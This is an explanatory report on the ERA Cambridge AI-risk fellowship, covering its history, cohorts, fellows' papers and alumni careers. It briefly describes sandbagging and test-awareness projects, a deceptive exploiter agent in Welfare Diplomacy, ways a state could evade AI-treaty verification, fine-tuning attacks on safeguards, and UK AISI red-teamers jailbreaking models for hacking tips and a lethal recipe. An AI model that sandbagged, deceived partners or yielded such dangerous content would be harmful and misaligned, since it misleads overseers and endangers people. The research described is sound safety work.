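# What ERA Cambridge fellows produced and where they went afterwards

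## The Cambridge fellowship and its cohorts, 2021 to 2026

ERA is a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, England, that pays people to spend eight to ten weeks on a research project about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its fellowship began in 2021 under a project called the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Until 2023 fellows worked on pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as on AI. The fellowship has run every summer since it began, and ERA added a winter round in 2026. Roughly 170 people have taken part. Public sources give a fair picture of what many of them wrote and where they went next. How much of this they owe to the fellowship is harder to say, and depends partly on whom the programme admits and what it tries to do for them.

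### From CERI to ERA

Nandini Shiralkar founded CERI in April 2021, while studying engineering at Cambridge, to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it. The summer fellowship was its main programme. Other activities developed around the fellowship, including an introductory course run entirely by students. In December 2022, Shiralkar announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that a new non-profit, the Existential Risk Alliance, would run the fellowship from 2023, and that CERI would go back to being a university student group (*Announcing ERA*, nandini, 2022).

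The organisers changed the name because programmes called CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI already existed, and they were tired of explaining which one theirs was. Shiralkar added in the comments that a name without "Cambridge" left room to run a similar programme elsewhere. One commenter thought losing the prestige of the Cambridge name was worse than the confusion. The fellowship ultimately kept "Cambridge" in its title and has stayed in the city.

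CERI and then ERA ran the fellowship mainly to train researchers, though they welcomed publications. In a footnote to its list of talks from the 2022 closing symposium, CERI explained that its theory of change (its account of how the programme was supposed to do good) rested more on training aspiring researchers, with a view to "counterfactually more impactful careers", than on the direct impact of their work that summer. In 2023 ERA set four objectives for the fellowship: to deepen fellows' understanding of existential risk, to build their skills, to let them test whether a career in the field suited them, and to connect them with other researchers. In Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), Shiralkar called the fellowship "a hub for building a community among peers who share a common mission" and hoped that fellows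 would leave as more impactful researchers.

By that standard, a summer paper is only indirect evidence of whether the programme worked, and a thin one is no great failure. ERA's emphasis has since shifted somewhat. It now describes itself as a "talent and research organisation" and lists advancing research and building institutions alongside developing people, so it is fairer to judge recent cohorts on their research than it would have been in 2022.

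### The move to AI alone

AI was one subject among several in the early rounds. Of the 21 fellows whom CERI listed for the 2022 symposium, six worked in its two AI streams, six on biological risk, four on nuclear risk, two on extreme climate change and three on miscellaneous questions. Applicants leaned further towards AI a year later, when the two AI streams drew 294 of the 631 applications. For summer 2024, ERA (2024) restricted the fellowship to AI safety and governance and referred people with other interests to a programme at the University of Chicago.

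The only reason ERA gave in the announcement was that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows in 2023, asked in the comments what had changed, since AI had fitted that description the year before as well. ERA replied with two arguments. One was that good mentors and research managers were nearby, because Cambridge had strong AI researchers, the fellowship was now working with two university groups, the Krueger AI Safety Lab and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and its office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub.

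ERA's other argument, which it called the more crucial one, was that alumni from the AI streams had gone on to do significant research and build careers, and that four of the six alumni it had profiled were doing AI safety work after the fellowship. ERA took this as a sign that people early in their careers could have an impact more easily in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear or climate policy. It added that the choice reflected its own strengths and did not mean it ranked the other risks lower. Von Knebel and another former research manager doubted that the alumni record supported the argument, and ERA itself had warned that the six profiles were not representative.

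Project titles show how much the fellows' work changed between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 list includes "Investigating India-Pakistan nuclear risk", "Reimagining epidemic sovereignty" and "Estimating the risks from super pest outbreaks on the global food system". ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes "Automated Sandbagging Auditing Games" (sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could), "Verifying inference KV cache offloading", which concerns the intermediate results a language model stores as it generates text, and "Historical Precedents for a Chinese AGI Program". The AI projects have also become narrower. A 2022 fellow planned to explore "surprising generalization behavior in neural networks", a topic broad enough for a doctorate, while a 2026 fellow is trying to determine from a model's internal states whether it has detected that it is being tested.

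Some topics have also continued across cohorts. In 2022 a fellow asked how developers and deployers should share the burden of one article of the EU's draft AI Act. In 2026 another worked on the criteria companies use to decide whether a risk is acceptable under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ERA's work also still touches on the older subjects. A 2025 fellow with a background in nuclear safeguards examined what AI governance could borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification tools, and biosecurity has returned in a separate ERA programme on AI and biology.

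### What a fellow does

Fellows start work on their projects before they reach Cambridge. In 2023 applicants outlined a topic in their application, and those whom ERA accepted refined it with a research manager, who also helped them find a mentor. Mentors are outside researchers who know the field and advise on the content of the project. ERA conceded in 2023 that mentors had more influence than its own staff over the direction of the research. Research managers are ERA staff who meet each fellow every week and help with planning, obstacles and career decisions. When recruiting in 2025, ERA expected one research manager to oversee up to 15 projects.

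Shiralkar, again posting as nandini (2023), described the schedule of the eight-week version in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*. Each fellow submitted an abstract by the end of week one, including how the project might reduce risk, and gave a midpoint presentation in week five. The research symposium and the deadline for the final deliverable were both in week eight. ERA accepted internal documents and forum posts as well as papers, and some 2022 talks were kept off the internet because of information hazards or for other reasons, so published papers undercount what fellows produced. ERA also arranged teaching alongside the projects. It counted 34 speaker events in the summer of 2023, starting with a two-day introduction to the study of existential risk for fellows new to the subject.

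Fellows' pay has risen since 2023, when they earned the equivalent of £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for eight weeks, and those in Cambridge also had free accommodation. The current stipend is £10,000 for ten weeks, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. ERA also covers lodging, transport, visas and meals during working hours. A few of the strongest fellows can stay on in funded, full-time positions for six months or more, so a paper that appears a year after the fellowship may have taken much more than ten weeks of work.

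Each fellow now belongs to one of three tracks:

- **Technical AI safety** is about the models themselves. Fellows test for dangerous capabilities, study what happens inside a model, or look for ways to keep control of systems whose goals may not match those of their operators.
- **AI governance** covers regulation, the safety policies of AI companies, and cooperation between states.
- **Technical AI governance** supplies tools that let a regulator or a foreign government check what developers are doing, for example by measuring the computing power they use or by verifying through the hardware what a data centre is running.

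The borders are loose. In summer 2026 a project on British labour policy sat in the technical governance track.

### How many fellows, and out of how many

| Round | Fellows | Length | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | at least 6 (by subtraction) | – | – |
| Summer 2022 | 24 | 10 weeks | about 650 |
| Summer 2023 | 31 | 8 weeks | 631, from 556 people |
| Summer 2024 | 28 | 8 weeks | – |
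| Summer 2025 | 30 | 8 weeks | – |
| Winter 2026 | 26 | 8 weeks | – |
| Summer 2026 | 24 | 10 weeks | – |

These numbers vary in reliability. The two 2022 numbers come from a forum commenter, who took them from a survey of several summer programmes. Shiralkar replied to the comment without disputing them, though CERI's symposium list has only 21 names. The numbers from 2024 onwards are counts of the people in ERA's *Our Fellows*, ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* and the two lists for 2026. The 2021 number is only an inference. Shiralkar expected the total to pass 60 by the end of summer 2023, and the 2022 and 2023 cohorts account for 55 of those.

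The 2023 cohort had 31 fellows, though ERA's later review of its events gives 24. Oscar Delaney, then a research manager, wrote in *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) that ERA planned about 20 places, found more good applicants than it could house, and added remote places, bringing the total to 31. The figure of 24 appears in a passage about bringing researchers together and most likely counts only the fellows who were in Cambridge. According to Trinity College's article, all 31 came to the city, which is inconsistent with some places being remote.

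ERA ran a winter cohort in 2026. The notice *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* advertised an eight-week programme from 2 February to 27 March, and ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists 26 people. One of them, Jacob Davies, is now a research manager at ERA, which describes him as a former fellow, and this indicates that the programme went ahead. The summer round lasted ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September, according to C2D3's *ERA* notice at the University of Cambridge. ERA (2026) has scheduled the next round, also ten weeks long, for January to March 2027.

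ERA's own totals are larger and cover more than the fellowship. In ERA's *Join the Team* (2025), a recruitment document from September of that year, the organisation counted "over 120" early-career researchers from more than ten countries, supported through its "research fellowship and conferences". Its website in 2026 has "200+ researchers" from more than 30 countries, supported "through our programmes". The fellowship alone comes to just under 120 by the end of summer 2025 if one takes Shiralkar's 60 and adds the next two cohorts, so the 2025 figure can include very few people who only attended a conference. Adding the two cohorts of 2026 gives around 170. (One of them counts twice, since Carson Ezell was a fellow in both 2022 and 2024.)

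That leaves about 30 people who are not on the fellowship lists. They probably came through ERA's newer programmes on AI and biology and on AI security and hardware verification (called FASR), which now have separate research managers, but ERA gives no breakdown. The cohort lists are therefore a better denominator than the 200 for calculating what share of fellows reached a given kind of job.

Just under 4% of applications to the fellowship succeeded in 2022, judging by that year's figures. In 2023 ERA interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, about 5% of applications or 5.6% of the people who applied. It ranked candidates within each subject by an average of their written application and interview scores, weighted five to three, and then decided by judgement how many places each subject should have. ERA had asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the written form, but the 17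 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average. People selected this way would often have done well without the fellowship, which evaluators call a selection effect.

ERA also admits more experienced people than it used to. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and in 2023 ERA considered several applicants over-qualified. It now invites researchers "at any career stage" and professionals from law, security and policy. Only three of the 24 fellows profiled for summer 2026 are explicitly described as current undergraduates, and perhaps two more are taking first degrees in engineering. The same cohort includes a former AI adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister and someone who spent a decade at Google. For people like these, a good job after the fellowship is weaker evidence of its effect than it would be for a second-year student, although it may still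 be some evidence if they have changed fields.

In 2023 the ERA team considered asking applicants what they would do with the summer if ERA turned them down. The answers could have been useful evidence of the programme's counterfactual effect, and Delaney noted that favouring people without other good options might increase that effect. The team left the question out because it would have rewarded applicants for making their alternatives look worse than they were.

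## Research that fellows produced

In December 2025, ERA's research page listed nine works by fellows, two from the 2023 cohort and seven from 2024. They range from a board game for testing language models to a catalogue of ways to detect secret data centres. The easiest papers to check all had co-authors at other institutions, so a fellow's name on a paper is weak evidence of how much ERA contributed to it.

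### A board game that rewards disarmament

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring of the board game Diplomacy to measure how well language models cooperate. Its lead author, Gabriel Mukobi, was a 2023 fellow. In the original game, seven players compete to be the first to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres. The game attracts AI researchers because players negotiate in private before they move, but only one player can win, so much of the skill lies in deceiving the others.

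In their version the game ends after a fixed number of years and nobody wins. Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible, and earns them every winter by a simple rule:

points for the year = supply centres held − military units on the board

Disarming can earn a country more points, but it is risky unless everyone does it. Suppose France ends the year with five centres. If it keeps five units, it earns nothing. If it disbands three of them, it earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, and Germany can do the same without lowering France's score. But if Germany keeps its army and takes a centre that France has left empty, France earns only 4 − 2 = 2 points and Germany earns one more than before.

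Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, general disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing plans alone. They also showed that players do better by disarming early than by waiting. But an early peace holds only if the others can rearm and punish a player who cheats.

The experiments used six language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, one model played all seven powers for ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The team scored each game by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is low if even one player does badly. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude 2.0 also beat random moves, but many of the other models did not. GPT-4's players proposed non-aggression pacts, divided up the unclaimed centres with little argument and disbanded most of their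 units. They never rearmed in the five games the team examined.

This made GPT-4's players easy to exploit. The team built a player that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed, then switched to a policy trained to win ordinary Diplomacy, and finally disarmed again to collect points. Just one such player could profit at the others' expense. GPT-4's players kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it began attacking, so they lacked the skill that the equilibrium in the proof depends on.

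Most games used more than three million tokens (words or parts of words), which limited the team to five games per condition and a single game for each set of exploiters. It is also unclear how well results from a board game apply to cooperation elsewhere. The models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still use the game. *DSGBench* (2025) includes it among its strategy games for testing AI agents, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a four-year version to test machine translation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used the standard rules instead, with 20 matches per model, and found that larger models generally played better.

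ERA funded Mukobi during the project. The second author, Hannah Erlebach, worked on it as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so the paper came out of two fellowships.

### Testing whether steering works

Steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In one popular method, contrastive activation addition, researchers run the model on pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing the behaviour they want and the other its opposite. They average the differences between the two sets of activations to get a steering vector, then add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes, hoping to make the model more honest, for example.

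Researchers had often tested these vectors on multiple-choice questions too. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) showed that success on such questions may not carry over to ordinary writing. Itamar Pres was a 2024 fellow. The team instructed Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, never to let users change it, and then steered it towards being "corrigible", or willing to accept changes. When they asked it to authorise a more formal tone, it chose yes if given the options yes and no, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

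Reading the model's output can also make steering look less effective than it was. The team steered the model towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about taking a new car now or a better one in a year. Its completion favoured waiting, but the model had given "latter" and "immediate" the same probability as the next word, 39% each, and most of the other likely words were short-sighted. A different random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer.

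Pres and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how steering changes the likelihood that a model writes a given answer. They took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write continuations that either matched the target behaviour or contradicted it. Good steering should make the matching continuations more likely and the contradicting ones less likely. They reported these two effects separately and focused on cases where the unsteered model least favoured the target behaviour, since those left the most room for improvement.

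By this measure an alternative method, inference-time intervention, worked fairly well for truthfulness. In the hardest quarter of cases it raised the normalised log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. Contrastive activation addition did worse. Its vector for short-sightedness lowered the normalised log-likelihood of short-sighted continuations by 0.02 and of far-sighted ones by 0.05, so the model became less likely to write either.

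These are small effects in one small model, and GPT-4's continuations may not resemble anything Llama would write. The paper is better evidence that multiple-choice tests can mislead than that any particular steering method fails. Daniel Tan and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that steering was unreliable.

Later work has mostly strengthened those doubts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the average answer in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual cases moved the opposite way. Vectors worked better when the activation differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines this pattern further. The lead author of the 2025 paper is probably Joschka Braun, another 2024 fellow, whose ERA project was called "Limitations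 of contrastive activation steering in LLMs". *SteerCheck* (2026), which reviews the evidence that steering tests are unreliable, credits Braun and colleagues with a finding like that paper's.

### Checking compliance with an AI treaty

Governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that limits AI if they cannot tell whether others are cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect AI training that uses more computation than a treaty allows, and data centres that are secret or too large. It groups the methods by the access each requires.

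| Access needed | Methods | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, secrecy rules, home-made chips, shell companies |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware or code, doctored logs |
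| Agreed rules for how chips are made | Location tracking, automatic reporting of forbidden uses | Altered chips or firmware, false locations |

If a state built its data centre underground at a power plant and pumped the waste heat into a large lake, satellites would have no cooling units to photograph and much less heat to detect. The plant's own operations would mask the electricity use. Customs records might still reveal the chips, unless the state made them itself. A state with its own chip industry could plausibly defeat most of the methods that need no access, and the other side would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

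Wasil and colleagues propose combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. For example, a tip from an insider could trigger an inspection, and inspectors could check chips against a register of serial numbers. Much of this has precedents. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, and Nvidia has sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detect cryptocurrency mining. The chip-based methods need the most development and would not cover advanced chips already in circulation.

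The paper is a survey based on published literature and informal interviews, and its authors did not test any of the methods. They call it an initial step, not a comprehensive overview. The abstract lists ten methods, while a diagram at the end lists twelve. The paper does not cover how to detect forbidden uses of a model after training or how to respond to a state caught cheating.

Others were working on the same problem. Three months later, Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) breaks the task into smaller goals, starting from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a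 draft treaty that would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not verify their use.

Some of the newer work is more technical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, but does not address undeclared data centres like the one in the underground example. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, cites the fellows' paper. The citation shows that researchers still use that paper, but not that it has influenced any government.

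ERA's research page credits the paper to Tom Reed and Jack Miller, both 2024 fellows, but they were its second and third authors. The lead author, Akash Wasil, gave both Georgetown University and ERA as affiliations and does not appear in ERA's list of 2024 fellows. That list gives Reed and Miller projects quite different from the paper, one on making language models more faithful by having them execute code and the other on how the models make ethical decisions. Pres's listed project also differed from his paper, so these listings are a poor guide to what fellows publish.

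### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published, anyone can download the model and train it further. A few hundred steps of this further training, called fine-tuning, are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien was a summer 2025 fellow.

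The team used biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter first searched for about 6,000 technical terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit AI lab that led the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones. In the main phase of training, the team skipped this review and dropped everything the search had caught, about 8% of documents. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only in the milder of two versions. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

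The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data, keeping all other settings the same so that they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the relevant biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they also used stricter versions. On the version that didn't list the options, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge barely suffered, although EleutherAI reports slight losses with the stronger filter.

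To test whether the protection would last, the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. This took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models learned some of the material but still did worse than the unfiltered model. The team compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. Those models soon lost their protection, even when they were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

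O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They hope good training data will be harder for attackers to get than computing power, because the set they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody knows yet how much data an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied text. Filtering also seems a poor remedy for harmful tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as toxic language.

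A reader replying to O'Brien in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* objected that a capable enough model might work out the missing facts from general physics, chemistry and biology. Preventing that would mean removing knowledge or reasoning ability that makes the model useful. Experiments on small models cannot settle whether a more capable model could do this, and the objection becomes more serious as models get better at scientific reasoning.

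O'Brien has noted that Anthropic has since reached a similar conclusion with different methods, while OpenAI has since reported negative results. O'Brien has called for more public research to explain the difference. *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes 18 models that EleutherAI released to make such research easier.

### Who gets credit for Deep Ignorance

The paper came out in August 2025, the same summer as O'Brien's eight-week fellowship. Most of the research was probably done before he arrived in Cambridge, because training several models from scratch and then attacking them takes a long time. His profile among ERA's summer 2025 fellows also describes him as having "recently finished a contract with EleutherAI + UK AISI" (the UK AI Security Institute), the two organisations at the centre of the project. The writing and some of the later experiments may have overlapped with the fellowship.

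O'Brien's listed ERA project was "Deep Forgetting: Gradient Ascent During Pretraining Produces Tamper-Resistant Unlearning". It had the same aim as *Deep Ignorance* but used a different method. Gradient ascent trains a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed the text from the training data. The different title, together with the earlier contract, suggests that he brought *Deep Ignorance* with him to ERA. The title alone would be weak evidence because fellows often changed projects.

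ERA's role was modest, according to the paper. The fellowship partly funded O'Brien, and its acknowledgements list five other members of his cohort among those who contributed helpful discussions. O'Brien led the training and filtering, Stephen Casper led the attacks, and Stella Biderman had the original idea. Other organisations provided the computing power.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives the fellowship much more credit. It quotes an unnamed 2025 fellow, who writes that ERA had "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy". Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows had led the writer to focus on getting people at frontier companies to see the work. The writer is almost certainly O'Brien, the only one of the paper's ten authors in that cohort. He was in a good position to judge, but ERA chose the quotation to promote itself, and O'Brien (2025)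 wrote that he was due to become one of its research managers that winter.

These accounts are compatible if ERA mattered mainly towards the end. It could have improved the paper and brought it to more of the right readers without contributing much to the idea or the main experiments. It is not publicly known how many more people at AI companies read the paper as a result.

ERA may also have contributed to the paper through earlier cohorts. Jai Patel, a 2024 fellow, coordinated the work between EleutherAI and UK AISI. Xander Davies, a co-author at UK AISI, is probably the Alexander Davies who was a fellow in 2022. If ERA helped either of them enter the field, the effect on the paper would be even harder to measure.

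### Policy work and gaps in the record

Policy projects leave less to examine. In 2022 Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied how companies that make DNA to order can avoid supplying someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. They compared two ways to screen orders, checking them against lists and using machine learning to predict what a sequence does, and asked whether existing screening guidance was technically feasible. By that December they had written a policy briefing and were preparing a review paper, according to *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where one of their mentors worked.

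According to ERA, 2023 fellow Claire Dennis co-wrote the report *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* with people at the Simon Institute and UN University. Through those partners, the report could reach people who work on UN policy. It is not known whether either project changed a policy.

The public record of fellows' research is incomplete. ERA lists nine works and describes them as only "some" of that research. The list had nothing from 2021, 2022 or 2025, so it left out *Deep Ignorance*, which had been public for months, and the 2025 steering paper that is probably Braun's. There are recorded talks from 2022, but CERI marked five of the 19 as unavailable. Those five covered subjects as different as nuclear deterrence, crop pests and the EU AI Act, and CERI did not specify which of them it withheld as information hazards (information that could help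 someone cause harm).

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-documented work connected with the 2025 cohort. O'Brien has since worked on a follow-up at Geodesic Research, a non-profit. The follow-up found that training models on text about misaligned AI makes them less aligned, while training them on synthetic text about well-behaved AI makes them more aligned. ERA has published project titles but no results for the summer 2026 cohort. Those fellows finished only in September, and some of their papers may not be out yet. The record has too many gaps to calculate a meaningful publication rate for the fellowship from the known papers.

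## Where alumni went to work

The fellowship's main aim was training, so the jobs fellows took afterwards are better evidence of whether it worked than their papers. ERA's alumni page has the fullest public list, which named 27 people and their employers in December 2026.

| Kind of employer | Alumni | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Policy institutes and think tanks | 12 | Centre for the Governance of AI (4), RAND (2), Institute for Law & AI (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies, Future of Life Institute, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rethink Priorities |
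| Government institutes | 4 | UK AI Security Institute (3), US AI Safety Institute |
| AI safety research organisations | 4 | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Timaeus |
| Universities and academic institutes | 2 | Harvard, Mila |
| Companies and start-up programmes | 2 | Conjecture, Entrepreneur First |
| Funders and support organisations | 2 | Coefficient Giving, Constellation |
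| Magazines | 1 | Inference Magazine |

Nearly half of the alumni work at policy institutes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain, employs more of them than any other organisation. None work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These employer categories are approximate, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, also works on policy.

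The 27 are about 13% of the "200+" people ERA has supported, but that figure is not a success rate. ERA chose them because they are "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", and it describes them as only some of its alumni. Kyle O'Brien, for example, is missing despite his work at Geodesic Research. The 200 also include people from ERA's other programmes and fellows who finished in September and have had little time to find a job. But ERA had an incentive to show its best results, so the rest probably did less well on average.

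The 2024 cohort allows a slightly better calculation. About a third of the people on ERA's list of that summer's fellows (nine of 28) are also on the alumni page. The share working on AI risk could well be higher, given who is missing from the page. But at least three of the nine already had a connection with their listed employer when they were fellows.

The page is also partly out of date. Its list has Claire Dennis at GovAI, but a profile on the same page has her at Microsoft. Another entry refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the US government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. An unnamed 2023 fellow writes in a testimonial that they would very probably not have their "current position" without the fellowship. ERA identified the fellow as Iyngkarran Kumar in an earlier version of the page. He was a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute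 at the time, but ERA now lists him at GovAI.

### In government

Alexander Davies, a 2022 fellow, has one of the most prominent jobs on the list, leading the UK AISI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He goes by Xander, and because ERA's entry places him at UK AISI, he is almost certainly the Xander Davies who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*. He studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded an AI safety group, and later joined UK AISI's founding team. There he set up the team that tests the safeguards of AI models, according to *Xander Davies*, his profile at OATML, the Oxford research group where he began a doctorate in 2024.

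He still had that job in May 2026, at age 25. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and got hacking tips from it in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Researchers also used an algorithm to send another model thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture that someone could make at home.

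Xander Davies's Oxford profile doesn't list the Cambridge fellowship, and neither does *Xander Davies*, his profile from MATS, a larger AI safety fellowship. The Cambridge fellowship may still have helped him, since short biographies leave out most things. But someone who starts an AI safety group at university is likely to look for work in the field even without a summer in Cambridge.

Gabriel Mukobi, the 2023 fellow behind *Welfare Diplomacy*, founded Stanford's AI alignment group. In May 2024 he described himself as a research fellow at RAND who was about to start a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. ERA now lists him at the US AI Safety Institute, without a date or job title. He presumably went there after May 2024, and he may have left since, because ERA's entry uses the institute's old name.

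The other two alumni in government, Tom Reed and Jai Patel, were 2024 fellows and work at UK AISI. Reed had degrees in psychology and history and was already researching technical governance when he arrived.

### Claire Dennis and the international safety report

Before she came to Cambridge in 2023, Dennis had been a journalist covering conflict and organised crime in Latin America, a US diplomat in El Salvador, and a strategic planner in the office of the UN secretary-general. She had then taken a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, concentrating on climate change and AI. Her biography on the OECD's AI site, *Claire Dennis*, dates from shortly before the fellowship and describes her as a specialist in both subjects. She was therefore already moving towards AI when ERA accepted her, though she has called the fellowship "a pivotal step" in her career.

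After the fellowship, Claire Dennis looked for work at the UN and in the US government, and then became a research scholar at GovAI. She also advised the UN University on AI policy, according to UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis*, and studied how countries could share the benefits of AI. In August 2026, her affiliate profile at the Oxford Martin School, *Claire Dennis*, still listed her at GovAI. The claim that she moved to Microsoft therefore relies on ERA, but it is plausible because universities are often slow to update their affiliates' pages.

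ERA also writes that at GovAI she "led the International Report on AI Safety". This is a review of the science of AI risk, which the UK government initiated after its 2023 summit and for which 30 countries nominated advisers. The credits contradict ERA. In the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the chair is Yoshua Bengio, the scientific lead is Sören Mindermann and the lead writer is Daniel Privitera. Dennis is one of eight people from the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it then was, in the secretariat. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Dennis is not among its contributors. (Richard Moulange, a former ERA research manager, is in its writing group.)

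Dennis and Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment led *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an expert meeting that July. The paper asked how the UK, the UN and others could work towards scientific agreement on AI's risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explained in its summary that the UK-led report on these risks had a narrow scope and a mandate that was about to end, while the UN was planning its own report.

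ERA may have confused the paper with the report, or described a job in the report's secretariat as leading the report. The claim was not on the page in September 2025, so ERA added it later. Serving in the secretariat of such a report was still a good outcome for someone who had finished the fellowship less than 18 months earlier. The mistake is a reason to check ERA's other descriptions of its alumni against those of their employers.

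### Other paths, in and outside AI

Catherine Brewer became a fellow in 2022, after the first year of a degree at Oxford, and studied how governments adopt AI for surveillance. Brewer did a GovAI fellowship the following summer and helped run Oxford's student AI safety group. In July 2024 Brewer joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose staff page, *Catherine Brewer*, gives the title of programme associate. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its page, also titled *Catherine Brewer*, gives the title of associate programme officer for AI governance and policy. Both pages list the GovAI fellowship but not the Cambridge one.

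Coefficient Giving also funds ERA, so ERA counts a job at its own funder among its successes. There is no sign that Brewer was involved in the funding. The funder supported ERA in April 2024, before Brewer arrived, and lists a 2025 grant under a different programme, which builds capacity for work on global catastrophic risks.

Oscar Delaney took a less direct route. He studied maths, genetics and philosophy in Australia and spent the summer of 2022 on DNA screening. ERA employed him as a research manager in 2023, before he joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He was a research assistant there in February 2026, according to IAPS's *Oscar Delaney*. He has moved from biosecurity to AI, and now works on what the most advanced AI means for national security, according to The Cipher Brief's *Oscar Delaney*. He had also worked as a trader in Hong Kong and as a policy adviser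 in the Australian government.

ERA lists Jack Miller, a 2024 fellow, under "Entrepreneur First (def/acc)". Entrepreneur First is an investor that helps people find co-founders and start companies. "Def/acc" is short for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a small London cohort on this theme for September 2024, just after that year's fellowship.

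Miller is now chief technology officer of HelmGuard, which he founded in 2024 with John Daley, a former executive at the data company Palantir. Entrepreneurs First, as the investor now calls itself, lists HelmGuard among its companies. HelmGuard sells software that uses AI agents to monitor security risks and regulatory compliance, and it raised $7.3 million in September 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security*. Better cybersecurity could reduce some risks from AI, but most of HelmGuard's business appears to be ordinary corporate compliance. Whether Miller's work there counts as a success for ERA depends on how broadly one defines AI safety.

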